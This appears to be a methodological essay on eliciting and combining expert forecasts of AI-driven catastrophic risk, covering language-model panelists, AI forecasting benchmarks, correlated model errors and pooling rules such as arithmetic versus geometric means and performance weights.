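| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,000 attacks a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the humans and 158,000 for Opus. Estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts were too low compared with those from humans, and Opus's is far too high, so organisers can't fix the problem by scaling all models' answers up. The written reasons don't help either, because both models' reasons included the same limits, such as police attention and a saturated market.

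Changing the profile affected estimates less than changing the model. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 points per task between profiles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same profile. After the discussion round, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five profiles on one model therefore give mostly one opinion, and discussion removes most of the differences between them.

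Discussion also led one simulated expert to abandon a correct answer. The organisers' information sheet gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the average payment. When asked for the average ransom, the human experts started from $550,000, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth Opus expert read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but after seeing the summary it cut its estimate to $275,000 because its answer was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

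### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions. However, the institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare superforecasters with newer systems.

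Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of these questions can be settled with sports databases or climate records, while the company's clients ask about new situations with little data. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems are partly copying market prices. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its first objection applies directly to AI uplift.

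Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs its own contest between people and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be easily explained by luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August 2026.

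Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Including every bot erased about 60% of the gain that the best bots had made since the second quarter of 2025. This is a strong case for choosing models by their record, as long as the organisers judge them on different questions from the ones used to choose them.

### Conditional questions and rare events

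Uplift estimates depend on conditional questions, and only one test of whether models' forecasting skill carries over to these has been reported. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran it about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure in 2027.

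The institute is also using the strategy game Freeciv to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game and play it forward many times, with and without a single change, to see what happens in each case. A panel assessing real attacks can't make this comparison. Doing well on the test would show that a model can distinguish causes from indicators, but the test doesn't measure knowledge of terrorism.

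Language models are also weak at forecasting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. If models underestimate AI progress as human panels do, adding them to a panel won't correct the error.

Language models could help most with rare events. It takes about 250 questions to tell a forecaster who says 0.3% from one who says 1.5%. Few experts would answer that many, but a model could do it in an afternoon. Someone would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes. An overall ForecastBench ranking can't replace this test, because a system could match superforecasters on average and still give estimates five times too high whenever the true chance is below 1%.

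The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes models' forecasts of such events on a dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. At the dashboard's launch in September, the institute used the four models with the highest scores on a general index of AI capabilities, allowing one per model family, and reported the unweighted median of their forecasts. All four came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

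| AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Median of four models | Human experts, similar question |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |

Unlike the experts' forecasts, the models' forecasts imply that the yearly risk more than doubles after 2030, which fits better with a technology that keeps improving. But the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody has scored the models on anything similar.

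For the conditional forecasts, each model first predicts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the score equals the 75% quantile of that prediction. Under this condition, the estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times the models' overall forecast. This ratio isn't an uplift estimate, because the baseline is the overall forecast and a high score is also a sign of fast progress elsewhere.

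### When 241 models agree

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model had to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 models |
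|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

If the models were independent and unbiased, their average of 10.2% would be accurate to within about 0.6 points, which is implausibly precise. Kauk concludes that the answers "are not independent judgments" and probably reflect the training data, including published surveys of experts. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Models released since March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. The spread measures only how much the models differ, so it doesn't reflect any error they all share.

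Where the answers are known, researchers can measure the shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. For a simple average of equally accurate forecasters, the standard formula is:

> effective number = number of forecasters ÷ (1 + (number of forecasters − 1) × correlation)

At a correlation of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models, so going from three models to 241 would add almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of models that judge other models' answers.

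*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between the errors small models made when estimating quantities. In one of its tests, averaging 15 models didn't reduce their shared error, although it would have cut independent errors almost fourfold. Human experts share errors too, as the Japanese hazard maps showed, but they have at least read different things and worked in different places.

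Jackson and colleagues also warn that the models estimating the risk from AI are built in the same way as the models being assessed. A flaw that makes a model dangerous could therefore distort its estimate of the danger. They add that policymakers may trust human experts more, even if models forecast equally well.

### Giving models a place on the panel

Organisers should give models the same test questions and information as the human experts, and choose questions whose answers appeared after the models' training ended. They can then compare models with one another on a much larger set of questions.

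Reports should give the models' estimates separately from the experts'. If a government sees 0.3% from the experts and 1.5% from the models, it can ask why they differ. A single combined figure of 0.6% would hide the disagreement. Some of the apparent agreement in a mixed panel may also come from models that have read the experts' earlier forecasts.

If organisers do combine human experts and models, similar models should share the weight of one expert. Suppose a panel has nine human experts and ten simulated ones, five profiles on each of two models. With equal weights for all 19, the models get 53% of the weight. Counting each model once gives them 18%, and counting both as one expert gives them 10%. Organisers can't judge which models are similar by the developer's name alone, because the study of small models found that those from the same family shared no more error than others. They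 can measure how correlated the models' errors are directly, since models can answer enough test questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best teams on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament combined accurate models that made different mistakes.

Models may be most useful before the human panel meets. For a few dollars, an organiser can give several models a draft question in several wordings. If the answers cluster around two values, as they did at $165,000 and $550,000, the question probably has two readings, and the organiser can fix it before nine experts spend weeks answering it.

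## Combining the answers and reporting them

Suppose the three experts from the scoring example now estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic with and without an AI capability. Their weights come from their answers to the ten test questions.

| Expert | Performance weight | Risk without the capability | Risk with it | Expert's own uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2-fold |
| B | 0.02% | 0.5% | 5% | 10-fold |
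| C | 36% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2-fold |

With the capability, B's estimate is 50 times A's. The combined estimate depends mostly on what the organisers do with B's answer.

### Four pooling rules

Organisers can report the arithmetic mean or the median of the answers, or they can take the geometric mean of odds. For that, they convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds, take the cube root and convert the result back:

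> cube root of (0.001001 × 0.05263 × 0.005025) = 0.00642, or a probability of 0.64%

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) lists all three among the rules that need no data on past accuracy. The performance-weighted mean needs such data because it is an arithmetic mean with the weights from the table above.

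| Rule | Risk without the capability | Risk with it | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.27% | 1.87% | 7.0 | 1.60 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.18% | 0.64% | 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.25% | 0.50% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Performance-weighted mean | 0.12% | 0.25% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

Two of the three experts think the capability doubles the risk, but the ratio of the mean risks is seven. That ratio is an average of the experts' own ratios, weighted by their baselines. B's baseline is five eighths of the total, so B's tenfold uplift gets five eighths of the weight. Murray and colleagues also report uplift as a ratio of mean risks, but they use one baseline for all their experts, so no expert gets extra weight from a higher baseline.

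If B had said 20% instead of 5%, the mean risk with the capability would be 6.9%, and the uplift would be 26-fold. The geometric mean would rise only to 1.1%, and the median would stay at 0.5%. The median can fail to reflect even a large minority. If 22 experts on a panel of 46 said 50% and the rest said 0.3%, the median would be 0.3%, although the mean would be 24%.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because very low answers can dominate it. If A had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.06%. If A had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever B and C said. This matters in practice because a quarter of the first-round answers in the survey by Parry and colleagues were 0.005% or lower.

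### The arguments for each rule

If exactly one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is the correct estimate. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 5% adds 1.67 percentage points to the estimate, however low the other answers are. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this argument against the geometric mean, and adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms, since doubling the probability doubles the expected deaths.

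The essay also shows that probabilities combined with a geometric mean may not add up to 100%. Suppose one of three groups carried out an attack, and each of three experts gives a different group 50% and the other two groups 25% each. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for every group, which adds up to 97.5%. Organisers could therefore get a different total if they split an epidemic risk by type of attacker than if they asked about it as a whole.

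The case for the geometric mean is that an extreme answer may reflect strong evidence. An expert who says one in a million presumably has a reason, but the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes that answer from one in a thousand. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who each checked on a developing situation at a random time. Those who checked later knew more and tended to give more extreme answers. In this simulation, averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities.

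Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, link the choice of pool to the scoring rule by comparing each pool with picking an expert at random. The arithmetic mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds gives the largest in the logarithmic score. The guarantee gives equal importance to years with and without an epidemic, so a health ministry might well prefer the arithmetic mean, even though the logarithmic score's better separation of small probabilities seems to favour the geometric mean for rare attacks. For A, B and C, the geometric mean improves the logarithmic score by 0.013 in either case, while the arithmetic mean improves it by 1.09 if an epidemic happens and by 0.0003 if none does.

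Neither mean is right if the experts have independent evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the organisers should then multiply the odds and correct for the experts' starting estimate. Suppose A, B and C all started at 0.25%. A's evidence then divided the odds by 2.5, B's multiplied them by 21 and C's doubled them. Together these changes raise the risk to 4.0%, close to B's answer. If the experts had started at 1%, the same three answers would combine to 0.26%. This rule is hard to use because organisers rarely know the starting estimate and experts on a panel share much of their evidence. But it shows that B could be nearly right even if A and C have reasoned well from what they know.

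Tammet and colleagues simulated bets to measure how much it costs a gambler to combine forecasts with the wrong rule. When two forecasts were based on independent evidence, a gambler who averaged them typically had 54% as much money after ten bets as one who multiplied the odds. Multiplying the odds was about as costly a mistake when only one of the forecasts applied.

The organisers can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies. Another commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. A reply imagines the same ten answers to a different question, the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people work out from the sequence's length that a match is very unlikely. The tenth has looked it up and found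 it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The organisers have to read B's reasons to tell whether B is more like the tenth person in the lottery example or the one who looked up the sequence.

### How the rules perform on questions with known answers

On ordinary forecasting questions, the arithmetic mean usually does worst. About 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus allow a comparison, with the average logarithmic penalty as the measure:

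| Rule (lower is better) | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.438 | 0.392 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the pooling rule. This supports unequal weights in general, but these weights were based on recency, not calibration scores.

The comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it included none as low as A's 0.1%. The two means differ threefold for A, B and C, but they are close for forecasts in the middle of the scale. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds is 57%.

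Extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1, works in tournaments but could make the panel's estimate worse. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which it improved forecasts. But it moves a forecast away from 50%, which for a rare event always means towards zero. With a multiplier of 1.5, the panel's geometric mean would fall from 0.64% to 0.05%, half the lowest expert estimate.

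Inviting more experts may not make the arithmetic mean reliable. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that the errors in experts' best guesses seem to have very fat tails, so huge errors are far more common than on a bell curve. Its simulations show that averages of such numbers may not converge as more are added.

### Averaging ranges

When experts estimate a quantity, the organisers have to combine whole ranges. Some average the quantiles, taking the mean of all the 5% quantiles, then of the medians, then of the 95% quantiles. Suppose A, B and C estimate the number of serious attempts to start an epidemic in the next decade:

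| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Averaged quantiles | 8 | 19 | 37 |
| Averaged distributions, equal weights | 1 | 4 | 89 |

Averaging the quantiles produces a view that nobody on the panel holds. A and C think the number is almost certainly below 8, and B thinks it is more likely than not to be above 37. Pooling the distributions keeps both possibilities, so someone planning for the worst can see B's high estimate in the upper end of the range.

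*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) defends averaging quantiles. It shows that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a narrower distribution. This can help when the experts are well calibrated, because averaging their probabilities makes the range too wide.

Most experts aren't well calibrated, though. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which overlaps neither expert's range and is no wider than either, so their disagreement adds nothing to the stated uncertainty.

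*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the methods on 49 panels. Averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 panels, compared with two for the equal-weight pool and three for performance weights. Performance weights had an advantage because Cooke tested them on the same questions he used to set them. Averaged quantiles and the equal-weight pool don't use those questions to set weights, so the comparison between these two is fair, and it is strong evidence against averaging quantiles when experts disagree.

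### What to do about B

The performance-weighted estimate is almost the same as it would be without B's answer. If B had said 50% instead of 5%, the estimate would still be 0.25%.

B received that weight because seven of the ten test answers fell outside B's ranges. Four were below and three were above, so the ranges were too narrow but not consistently too high. The record therefore casts doubt on the precision of B's 5% but gives little reason to think the true risk is lower. The test questions may also have covered laboratory work, while B's concern comes from knowing something about terrorists. B is in the minority, but so were the geologists who had evidence of much larger waves before the 2011 tsunami.

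The argument for limiting B's influence is also strong. B's answer accounts for 89% of the equal-weight mean, much as one earthquake expert dominated the hazard estimates for American nuclear plants. If everyone else on a panel of 46 says 0.3%, a single answer of 50% adds 1.1 percentage points to the mean, more than three times the others' estimate. An expert who wants strict regulation could exaggerate without penalty, since nobody will find out the true probability. If organisers always defer to the expert with the highest estimate, the result depends on whom they happened to invite.

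Organisers can also ask the experts to agree on a combined distribution. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first give their own distributions, then discuss them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) tried this with a panel for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, and the agreed distributions did better than either equal or performance weights. This result comes from only one panel, and an agreed distribution doesn't show whether a dissenter changed their mind or gave in.

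I don't expect any formula to settle this, so the published results should include B's answer and reasons even if B has almost no weight in the main estimate.

### Mixing equal and performance weights

A compromise is to give every expert a guaranteed minimum:

> mixed weight = m × performance weight + (1 − m) × equal weight

The organisers choose m, between 0 and 1. The results for the panel are:

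| m | B's weight | Risk without the capability | Risk with it | Ratio | B's share of the risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.27% | 1.87% | 7.0 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.19% | 1.06% | 5.4 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 3.0 | 41% |
| 1 (performance weights) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.25% | 2.0 | 0.4% |

An even mix is much closer to equal weights than one might expect, because B's estimate is so much higher than the others that it makes up two fifths of the total even at a weight of 3.4%.

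One way to choose m is to treat it as the probability that skill on the test questions carries over to the target question. The mixed estimate then averages over two cases, one where skill carries over and one where it doesn't. Averaging is correct here because only one of the cases applies. Organisers might set m to 0.8 for a question about the share of novices who complete a laboratory task, and to 0.2 for a question about the number of people who want to start an epidemic. These values would be judgements, but readers could see them and try others.

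Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, let the data set the mix. They point out that an expert who answered ten different test questions would get a different weight, so each weight is only an estimate. They move it towards a common mean:

> adjusted weight = k × original weight + (1 − k) × common mean
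>
> k = variance between experts ÷ (variance between experts + variance of this expert's weight)

The less certain an expert's weight is, the further it moves. In theory this should reduce the average error in the weights. But the results were inconclusive when Dharmarathne and colleagues tested the pooled estimates on held-out questions in the two studies with enough data.

Counting the test as fewer questions, as the Montserrat scientists did, also limits the weights. Halving the number of questions gives B 2% of the weight, which raises the estimated risk with the capability to 0.39% and the estimated uplift to 2.5-fold. The drawback of all these methods is that an expert with a guaranteed weight loses less by exaggerating.

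### A procedure for reporting the result

Organisers can do most of the work before anyone answers a target question:

1. Publish the test questions' subjects, the scoring rule, the cut-off, the pooling rule and the value of m, if there is one. Include the grounds for discarding an answer, such as a misread question.
2. Choose the main estimate in advance, so that nobody can pick the most convenient one later.
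3. After the panel, publish every expert's answers with and without the capability, their reasons and their test scores, under labels instead of names.
4. Report the risks, their ratio and their difference under both equal and performance weights.
5. Repeat the calculation without each expert and without each test question.
6. State which decisions would change.

Publishing each expert's answers lets readers combine them with a different rule, and Murray and colleagues hope that detailed numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree. Parry and colleagues have already reported the median for the most accurate fifth of their participants alongside the median for all participants.

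Leaving out one expert at a time gives these results for the risk with the capability:

| Expert left out | Equal weights | Uplift | Performance weights | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.87% | 7.0 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| A | 2.75% | 7.3 | 0.50% | 2.0 |
| B | 0.30% | 2.0 | 0.24% | 2.0 |
| C | 2.55% | 9.3 | 0.10% | 2.0 |

Without B, the two methods give nearly the same results, so B accounts for almost all of the difference between them. The performance-weighted risk has its own weakness, because it varies fivefold depending on whether A or C is left out. The performance-weighted uplift stays at two only because A and C gave the same ratio.

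Test questions matter less on this panel. If A's and C's results differ on only one question, then as each question is left out in turn, C's weight ranges from 29% to 61% and the performance-weighted risk from about 0.22% to 0.34%. B's weight stays below 0.2%. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, object to using this procedure to compare performance weights with equal weights, but it is still a useful check on how much one panel's result depends on a single question.

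For the last step, suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would remove all the risk that the capability adds. The safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is $16 billion a year under equal weights and $1.2 billion a year under performance weights. A safeguard that costs $1 billion is worth buying under either set of weights, and one that costs $20 billion isn't worth buying under either. In those cases, the organisers can tell the government that the choice of weights doesn't change the decision.

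If the safeguard costs $5 billion, equal weights and performance weights lead to different decisions. The capability adds 4.5 percentage points of risk if B is right, and 0.15 points, the average of A's and C's answers, if B is wrong. At that price, the safeguard is worth buying if there is more than an 8% chance that B is right. That chance is 33% under equal weights and 0.02% under performance weights. A government that has read B's reasons can at least consider whether 8% is too high an estimate of that chance.
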